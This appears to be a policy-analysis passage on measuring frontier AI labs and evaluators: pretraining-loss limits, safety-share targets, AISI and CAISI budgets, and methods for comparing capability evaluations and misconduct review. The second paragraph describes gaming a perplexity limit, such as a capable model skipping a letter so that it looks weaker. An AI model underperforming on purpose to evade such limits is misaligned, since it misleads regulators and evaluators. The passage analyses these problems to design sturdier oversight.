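AI companies are having a similar argument about how to measure models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a company could respect the limit and still improve its models during that stage.

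*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that companies could also manipulate perplexity directly. They note that a very capable model could surely do without the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text worse and so look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

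The same is true of safety shares. A target can do some good even if companies move towards it partly by relabelling, but figures from before and after its introduction are less comparable. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting data for a year before setting a target, and by requiring companies that change a definition to recalculate the previous year's figure. If a company reports a rise from 6% to 9%, but its new figure would have been 6.5% under the old definition, only half a percentage point of the increase came from a change in how it used its compute.

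### Comparisons that still work

Comparing one organisation's resources over time avoids many of these problems if its definitions and accounting stay the same. DSIT plans to cut AISI's annual budget by 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and then keep it flat until 2029/30. If prices rose by 2% a year, the flat budget would lose another 6% of its purchasing power. DSIT describes this funding as enough "to maintain current operations", but larger token budgets are making individual evaluations more expensive, so the same operations may cover fewer models or rely on shorter runs. The extra £120 million could more than make up for this, depending on how quickly AISI gets it.

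CAISI's budget of $11 million can also be fairly compared with the proposed $28 million, because NIST gives both figures on the same basis. The increase would give CAISI about two and a half times as much money of its own. Comparing the $28 million with AISI's £60 million does not similarly show how much more money one organisation has than the other.

Two evaluators can be compared directly if they test the same version of a model on the same tasks with the same token budget. The budget matters because AISI wants readers to interpret any estimate of a model's cyber risk in light of the compute behind it, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports.

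Suppose two evaluators each give the same model five attempts at each of 50 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt and the same grader. The first finds that the model can solve 30 tasks, and the second finds 22. If the transcripts confirm that the extra successes are real, the second evaluator missed at least eight tasks the model could solve. A reader can conclude this without knowing either organisation's budget, staff numbers or the share of resources it devotes to safety.

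The inputs may then help explain the gap. If the first evaluator spent 60 person-days and the second spent 20, a lack of time is a plausible cause, though the first may have been better at building scaffolds. Giving the second evaluator another 40 person-days would help show which explanation is right. If it then finds most of the missing eight, it needed more time, but if it finds none, it probably needs different skills or tools.

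A similar method works for incident review, where companies' caseloads are rarely alike. An auditor could add the same 50 transcripts of known misconduct to two companies' review systems, without telling the reviewers which they were, and measure how many each company caught and how long it took. A company that caught 45 within a day would have a better process for that kind of misconduct than one that caught 20 in a month, even if the slower company reported twice the safety share. The transcripts would have to look natural in both systems, which might be difficult if the companies' products are very different.
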